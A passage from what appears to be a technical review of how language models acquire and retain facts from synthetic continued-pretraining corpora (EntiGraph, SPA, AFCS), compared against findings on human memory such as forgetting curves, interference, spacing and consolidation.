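SPA leads EntiGraph by less than one percentage point, a gap too small to mean much with 4,609 questions, and the EntiGraph figure comes from the original paper. But SPA used a weaker generator, so the result is still good evidence that a fixed set of prompts can match an entity-based method.

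The table also shows that the quality of the generator matters. Training on 27 million tokens of question-answer pairs from GPT-4 Turbo worked about as well as training on 455 million tokens of pairs from gpt-oss-120b, nearly 17 times as much text.

Active Reading did poorly here, which Tang and colleagues attribute to weak strategies. On five documents, they trained a separate model on each strategy's output, and many of those models did no better than the original. The choice of generator may also have contributed. Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight model learned more from text it had written itself (66%) than from text by a 70-billion-weight model (62%). When Tang and colleagues had a Qwen model generate its own training text, Active Reading came within about a point of SPA.

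That second experiment used 200 short passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Tang and colleagues generated 120 million tokens from these passages, about 4,000 times their length. With SPA, accuracy on 974 questions rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, almost exactly the original model's accuracy with the passages in its prompt. Plain rephrasing reached 86.9%. So rephrasing doesn't always stall early, and it may be enough for a short passage with only a few facts.

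SEAL, an earlier method, uses reinforcement learning to reward a generator for text that improves the answers of a model trained on it. SEAL did better than SPA with very small amounts of text but worse at 120 million tokens, where it reached only 74.2% and its texts had become highly repetitive.

SPA may not need all seven prompts. With 22 million tokens of SQuAD text, all seven together scored 87.7%, the two best together scored 88.2%, and no single prompt scored above 85.5%. On QuALITY, the same two did slightly worse than all seven. The differences between two prompts and seven are small, and the experiments mainly suggest that a few good prompts are better than one.

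### AFCS: generation from single facts

In all these methods, the generator determines which details of a document are included. Its text may mention an award but omit who won it in 2010. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS* (atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis), try to prevent such omissions by first extracting atomic facts and then generating text for each one they select. An atomic fact is a minimal statement that a particular piece of the source supports, such as one row of a table.

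In AFCS, a method from Wang and colleagues, a Qwen model extracts facts from a source, using separate prompts for prose, tables, lists and numbers, and checks each fact against the source. It then writes summaries, rewordings, continuations and question-answer pairs around selected facts. Wang and colleagues extracted 313 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and produced 142 million texts. These texts covered 85% of a sample of source facts, compared with 73% for WRAP and 77% for Nemotron-CC, two methods that rewrite whole passages. The difference was larger for articles with at least 100 facts, where AFCS covered 83% and the others covered 61% and 67%.

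They continued pretraining OLMo-3-7B on 20 billion tokens from each method. AFCS did best on all four factual tests, but the model still answered few obscure questions correctly. Its accuracy rose from 3.6% to 5.6% on SimpleQA and from 23.1% to 29.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Training on text from an adapted version of EntiGraph barely improved the original model's scores, to 3.9% and 23.5%.

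The adapted version's poor result doesn't contradict the earlier success of EntiGraph, because the amount of text per document was so different:

| Experiment | Source documents | Generated tokens | Tokens per document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntiGraph on QuALITY | 265 | 455 million | 1.7 million |
| SPA on SQuAD | 200 | 120 million | 600,000 |
| WikiExpert | 6 million | 1 trillion | 170,000 |
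| AFCS on Wikipedia | 6.7 million | 19.3 billion | 2,900 |

Choosing facts carefully makes sense when each article gets only 2,900 tokens, while a generator with 1.7 million tokens per article has many chances to mention each fact. AFCS also didn't repeat most facts much, since it produced fewer than half as many texts as it extracted facts (though one text can contain several).

Both coverage and repetition seem to matter. Wang and colleagues trained models only on question-answer pairs and kept the number of training tokens constant. PopQA accuracy was 27.0% with several questions per fact, 25.7% with one question per fact and 24.8% when they left out half the facts. The full mixture of formats reached 29.8%.

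AFCS helped most with entities that people rarely look up. For those with 100 to 1,000 page views a month, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.6%. For the most popular group, it fell slightly, from 50.6% to 49.9%. This fits the idea that synthetic text makes up for scarce exposure, because popular facts already get plenty of exposure.

### Acquisition without a test of durability

These results show how well models acquire facts from synthetic text. They don't show how well the facts survive later training or conflicting evidence.

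An experiment with EntiGraph comes closest to testing retention. After continued pretraining, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, then asked it to summarize articles given only the title and author. Its summaries contained more of the main points than those of a model trained on the raw documents, and it added few false claims when asked for more detail. So at least some of the knowledge survived fine-tuning. But they didn't run the same test before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge the model lost.

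None of these studies tested whether a model retains new facts after it stops training on them. Lin and colleagues mixed the target documents with a great deal of other text, but the model kept training on both. Tang and colleagues tested their models at the end of training on the synthetic text. Wang and colleagues followed accuracy throughout training, but the model was still learning from the AFCS corpus at every point they measured.

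None of these main experiments showed the model conflicting evidence, either in the prompt or in later training, so the claim that synthetic continued pretraining makes new facts as durable as pretrained ones is untested.

Evidence from related experiments is mixed. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on varied synthetic documents mostly kept to plausible claims when challenged, though they used far more text for each claim. But the Hubble models forgot texts that had appeared 256 times early in pretraining, and O'Neill and colleagues found that describing a fact in varied examples didn't protect it from later training. A large synthetic corpus may create a strong memory that still fades once the model stops seeing the fact.

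Many of the facts learned from AFCS also seem to be weak. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 6.2% of questions correctly in one attempt and 37.5% at least once in 64 attempts. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses. But if the model has learned an answer and rarely ranks it first, the answer has no margin of probability over the wrong ones to protect it from later changes to the weights.

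### Costs

#### Generation errors

A synthetic corpus can repeat an extraction error in several texts. In an evaluation of 500 articles, 94.1% of the facts extracted for AFCS were correct. If that rate held for the whole corpus, about 18 million of the 313 million extracted facts would be wrong, although the check against the source should remove some of them. Leaving out that check lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points or less on each of the four factual tests, but these tests would probably miss most errors because they cover very few of the facts.

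Yang and colleagues read a few of the books and checked some of the generated text against them. They found no false statements, but warned that the generator might make more mistakes with difficult material such as research papers. Slocum and colleagues' work suggests that the trained model would not filter out such mistakes, since their models adopted many false claims even from documents labelled as false.

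#### Damage to older knowledge

At scale, Lin and colleagues needed a higher learning rate, which also damaged the model's existing abilities. They needed a large share of pretraining data to repair the damage. EntiGraph likewise relied on replaying pretraining data.

As a gentler approach, Wang and colleagues replaced 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in OLMo 3's mid-training with AFCS text. Compared with ordinary mid-training, this raised PopQA accuracy from 23.2% to 26.1% and the average on twelve general tests from 68.2% to 69.3%. Five of the twelve scores fell, by up to 2.8 points. Both models went through mid-training, so these drops reflect the removal of general text as well as any harm from AFCS itself.

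#### Compute and diminishing returns

EntiGraph trained the model on about 700 synthetic tokens for every source token, counting both passes. WikiExpert's 8 trillion tokens are more than half of the 15 trillion that Yang and colleagues give for the full pretraining of leading open models in 2024. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) still describes learning from small corpora after pretraining as highly data-inefficient.

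Each further gain requires more text than the last. On QuALITY, SPA's accuracy rose by 4.8 points between 27 million and 455 million tokens, or about 1.2 points for each doubling. Accuracy with question-answer pairs from the same generator started lower and rose at almost the same rate. If SPA's rate continued, another five points would require about 19 times as much text, or nearly 9 billion tokens to cover 265 articles and short books.

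## How far does human memory explain the pattern?

Research on human memory explains some of the differences between pretrained and fine-tuned facts, but some of its findings apply to language models better than others. Interference between similar memories has a close counterpart in neural networks. Researchers have tried scheduled review on language models, though the results are hard to trust. Forgetting in language models matches the human forgetting curve only in its general shape. Consolidation, the gradual process that makes new memories durable, is the weakest match because ordinary training contains nothing like it.

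| Human memory | Proposed counterpart in training | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting curve: people forget fast at first, then slowly | Loss of a fact over later training steps | A steep early loss that levels off |
| Interference: similar memories disrupt each other | Later training on similar facts | Similar material does more damage than unrelated material |
| Spacing effect: spread-out study lasts longer | Mentions scattered through training | Scattered mentions outlast the same number in one burst |
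| Consolidation: the brain gradually moves new memories into long-term storage | Replay of new facts among other material | A new fact stays fragile until replay has strengthened it |

### The forgetting curve

Hermann Ebbinghaus described the forgetting curve in 1885. He also proposed measuring memory by savings, the effort that earlier learning saves when someone learns the same material again. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn a week later, the savings are 8/20, or 40%. Psychologists often describe the curve as a power law, in which retention after a delay t is proportional to:

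t^(−b)

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) puts the exponent b at about 0.5 for people, which means that each tenfold increase in the delay cuts retention to about 32% of its previous level.

In the OLMo 2 rerun, the surviving share of a document's effect fell from 68% after about 1,500 updates to 39% after 5,000. That gives a power-law exponent of ln(0.68/0.39) / ln(5,000/1,500), or about 0.46, which is close to the human figure. Between 5,000 and 14,000 updates, the exponent is about 0.70. These estimates are rough because they come from three pooled intervals, but they suggest that the model's forgetting didn't slow down as much as a power law requires. Chang and colleagues' straight line against log time differs from a power law in the same way.

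A power law also never reaches zero, so the human curve gives no support to Chang and colleagues' learnability threshold.

The cause of forgetting also differs between people and language models. Psychologists have long debated whether human memories decay with time or whether other memories interfere with them. A language model's weights don't change with time alone, so all its forgetting comes from later training.

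Savings have also been a useful measure for neural networks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the early research, describes networks that failed every test of the old material but relearned it very quickly. Later studies found cases of more complete forgetting. When O'Neill and colleagues retaught a forgotten fact in a small test, they found no savings.

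### Interference between similar memories

In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal". The participants then learned to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. They forgot the original pairs fairly gradually.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) gave the first clear demonstration that a neural network can forget far more abruptly than people do. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. According to French, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and they found the same abrupt loss when they matched Barnes and Underwood's design more closely.

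The sums share most of their digits, so the network used many of the same weights for both sets. Early attempts to prevent forgetting mostly reduced this overlap, for example by making fewer units active for each input. The networks forgot less, but they also became worse at generalizing to new inputs.

Similarity seems to have the same effect in fine-tuning, since recall of pretrained facts collapsed most clearly when the new material closely resembled them. O'Neill and colleagues' crossed experiment also suggests that later training is the main influence on whether a model retains earlier facts. Interference therefore explains more of the pattern in these studies than any other idea about human memory.

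The comparison with human memory doesn't explain why people usually forget gradually while networks can forget all at once. The order of training may partly explain the difference, and even animals don't always forget gradually. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8. When the interval returned to 40 seconds, they relearned it no faster than they had learned it the first time. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

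Prior knowledge may also reduce forgetting. One early study found that catastrophic interference disappeared if a network first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain, because new examples then resembled what it had already learned. This suggests that pretraining should protect a language model, but it evidently wasn't enough to protect the facts that O'Neill and colleagues taught by repetition.

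#### Is competition enough?

Ray Barman and colleagues tried to separate decay from interference in a simulation. They stored 1,000 facts as embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence, and gave them dates spread over 30 simulated days. For each query, a search retrieved the most similar stored fact, with a penalty for older facts. With the penalty alone, the forgetting exponent was 0.009. When they added 10,000 distracting sentences, it rose to 0.46, near the human value.

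Both cases included the penalty for age, so the simulation shows that competition was necessary but not that it would be enough without ageing. The researchers also acknowledge that the human-like exponent appeared within a tuned range of settings. More importantly, the simulation involved no training. Adding a sentence to the store left every other sentence intact, whereas training a model on a new fact changes weights that old facts depend on.

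The simulation may still be a reasonable picture of facts that a model keeps but can't retrieve. Some psychologists distinguish a memory's storage strength from its retrieval strength, which falls as competing memories accumulate. The facts that Zheng and colleagues recovered by retraining fit this distinction well.

### Spacing and recency

The spacing effect is one of the best-supported findings about human memory. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments on repeated study of verbal material. Spaced study beat uninterrupted study of the same total length in 259 of 271 comparisons. The best gap between study sessions grew with the delay before the test. When the test came one day later, a gap of about a day was better than a few minutes, and when it came more than a month later, the best gap seemed to be longer than a day.

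The spacing effect in human memory may explain why pretrained facts are durable, because a pretraining corpus scatters mentions of a fact while fine-tuning often concentrates them. But the last scattered mention is also usually more recent than the last concentrated one, and that recency could contribute to the durability.

Ray Barman and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulation. They stored each of 100 facts three times, either within two minutes or over periods of up to two weeks, and tested retrieval on day 30. Retention was 99% for the most widely spaced facts and 23% for the most closely spaced. But they had added noise that grew as each copy aged, and the last copy of a widely spaced fact was only about two weeks old at the test, compared with a month for a closely spaced one. They concede that their result may show only that the "latest trace dominates under age-dependent corruption".

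A calculation with the OLMo 2 figures shows how much recency can matter. As in the earlier illustration, each exposure adds one unit, which fades separately:

| Arrangement of three exposures | Updates since each exposure | Remaining trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packed early | 14,000 / 14,000 / 14,000 | 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 |
| Spread out | 14,000 / 5,000 / 1,500 | 0.19 + 0.39 + 0.68 = 1.26 |
| Packed late | 1,500 / 1,500 / 1,500 | 3 × 0.68 = 2.04 |

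The spread-out fact ends up more than twice as strong as the one packed early, even though the calculation includes no benefit from spacing itself. When the last exposure to both facts is equally recent, the packed fact is stronger.

People show the opposite result. Experiments on human spacing usually measure the delay before the test from the last study session and keep it the same for every gap between sessions. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), for example, measured it from the second exposure. The recency of the last session therefore can't explain why spacing helps people remember. If spacing helps language models in the same way, each later exposure must improve recall more when the model has partly forgotten the fact.

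So far there is little sign of this. In the OLMo 2 rerun, four packed copies of a document left about the same trace as four spread over the run, though the packed group was small. In Hubble, where the last copies were about equally recent, packing them into the last quarter of pretraining worked better than spreading them out, as the calculation would predict. But Wei and colleagues tested both models at the end of training, and short gaps also work best for people when the test comes soon. A better test would train both models on other text before comparing them.

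Immediately after fine-tuning, recency should favor a new fact over facts from pretraining, because the model learned it later. The new fact loses this advantage as training continues, especially if the later text repeats the old facts and never mentions the new one.

*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (Janik, 2023) found that GPT-J recalled a list of facts better when filler text separated the list from its repetition, which resembles the spacing effect in human memory. But both copies were in the prompt and the weights never changed, so the experiment tested the model's use of context rather than its memory for facts stored in the weights.

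### Scheduled review

Flashcard programs space reviews by bringing back difficult cards sooner than easy ones. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (*When to Review*, 2026) adapted SuperMemo-2, an algorithm for such programs, to continued pretraining. Their method, spaced repetition training, is a form of replay in which the algorithm sets when each piece of text returns.

Whenever the model trains on an example, the algorithm first scores how well the model predicts it, from 0 to 5. The score depends on perplexity, which is 50 if the model is as uncertain about each token as it would be when choosing among 50 equally likely ones. A perplexity below 50 earns a 5, and 5,000 or more earns a 0. Each example also has an ease factor, which starts at 2.5, never falls below 1.3, and changes after a score of q by:

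0.1 − (5 − q) × [0.08 + 0.02 × (5 − q)]

The example is due again one step after a first success and six steps after a second success in a row. After that, the algorithm multiplies the previous interval by the ease factor and rounds up. A score below 3 counts as forgetting and resets the interval to one step.

Suppose the example is an old article about the Space Needle, and the model trains on it as soon as it is due:

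| Review | Training step | Score | Ease factor afterwards | Steps until next review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.70 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.70 | 17 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 2.38 | 1 |
| 5 | 26 | 4 | 2.38 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 4 | 2.38 | 6 |
| 7 | 33 | 4 | 2.38 | 15 |

The low score at step 25 sends the article back to the start of the schedule. It also lowers the ease factor, so after three more successes the interval is 15 steps, compared with 17 the first time.

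Atreya and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights, on recent changes to Wikipedia. They compared training without replay with three kinds of replay, each of which reserved a fifth of every batch for older Wikipedia text. They ran most of the same comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These are the scores on 500 multiple-choice questions about old Wikipedia content:

| Training | TinyLlama | Llama-3.2-3B |
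| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| No replay | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Uniform replay (random old examples) | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Replay of the hardest examples | 27.4% | not tested |
| Scheduled review | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Scheduled review beat uniform replay by 23.8 percentage points on TinyLlama and 5.4 on the larger model. Both methods reserved the same share of each batch for old text, so the researchers conclude that the timing of review made the difference. The comparison with the hardest examples suggests that concentrating on difficult text isn't enough, although that method gave TinyLlama its best score on new material, 38.8%.

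These scores may not measure retention of facts. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. TinyLlama scored far lower without replay, at 11.7%, which suggests that it had stopped answering in the expected form or had developed a bias towards certain options. Uniform replay only raised its score to the level of guessing. The paper's appendix also describes the test articles as held out from the training text. If they were, the test can't show that reviewing a fact preserved it.

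The results also depend on the amount of replay in an unexpected way. With scheduled review, TinyLlama scored 49.6% on old questions when old text made up 20% of each batch, but only 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. There is no obvious reason why raising the share from 20% to 35% would halve the score. The published margins of error reflect the choice of questions but not variation between training runs, so the 20% run may have gone unusually well by chance.

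It is also unclear how the schedule could have had much effect. At the listed batch size of 512, one pass through the new text takes about 77 steps and leaves room for about 7,900 old examples from a pool of 31,729, so most would never come up. If the algorithm picked at random among the examples that were due, fewer than 3% would come up twice, and the later intervals would hardly matter. The exact step counts aren't public, so the runs may have been longer.

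The larger model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 77.6% to 38.8% without replay and to 6.8% with uniform replay, while scheduled review kept it at 76.7%. Replay usually limits forgetting, but uniform replay did much worse than no replay here, so there may have been a problem with that baseline.

Scheduled review remains the most direct test of an idea from human memory on a language model. But its apparent success is weak evidence that spacing helps, because the experiment didn't compare different gaps between reviews while keeping the number of reviews and the time since the last one the same.

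### Consolidation

People with damage to the hippocampus and nearby structures often lose recent memories but keep old ones. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explain this by proposing two learning systems. The hippocampal system stores new experiences quickly. It then reactivates them in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which changes a little each time. Old memories survive the damage because the neocortex already stores them through these accumulated changes.

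The theory also explains why the brain would need both systems. A network can discover the structure shared by many experiences if it learns them gradually, alternating among them. Learning one new thing quickly in the same network could disrupt that structure, so a separate fast system stores the new memory while the slow one gradually learns it.

Part of this account applies well to language models. Pretraining is slow and mixes facts together, which is how the neocortex is supposed to learn. A burst of fine-tuning is more like the rapid learning that, according to the theory, a single network should avoid. The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning on new facts can damage old ones.

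Human memory doesn't explain how a fine-tuned fact could become durable, because standard training has no separate fast-learning store and no offline process, like the one often attributed to sleep, that moves facts between stores. A prompt can hold a new fact temporarily, but it leaves the weights unchanged. LoRA adds weights that take part in every answer, and nothing gradually transfers their contents into the original weights, so they don't serve as a separate fast-learning store either.

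Learning a fact early doesn't seem to be enough to keep a model from forgetting it, as the first-quarter Hubble model showed. Wen and Zhang's results for pretrained and edited facts resemble the pattern in patients with hippocampal damage, but the pretrained facts had probably also appeared many more times in training, which could explain the difference.

Replay is the closest counterpart in language models to the brain's reactivation of memories. In the theory of McClelland and colleagues, the brain reactivates new memories so that the slow system can absorb them, whereas developers of language models mostly replay old text so that training on new text doesn't erase it. Atreya and colleagues scheduled both old and new examples, which is closer to reactivation, although all the examples trained the same weights.

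Engineers can build a separate memory into other kinds of AI system. Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence* describes game-playing networks that store recent episodes in a buffer and train on them repeatedly in mixed order. The buffer keeps the original episodes, so the network can return to them after its weights have changed.

Simply merging similar memories is no substitute. When Ray Barman and colleagues combined nearby embeddings in a system that learned 100 image categories, they cut its storage by 62.5%, but the average loss on earlier categories rose from 0.10 to 0.39. Merging had removed the small differences that kept similar memories distinct.
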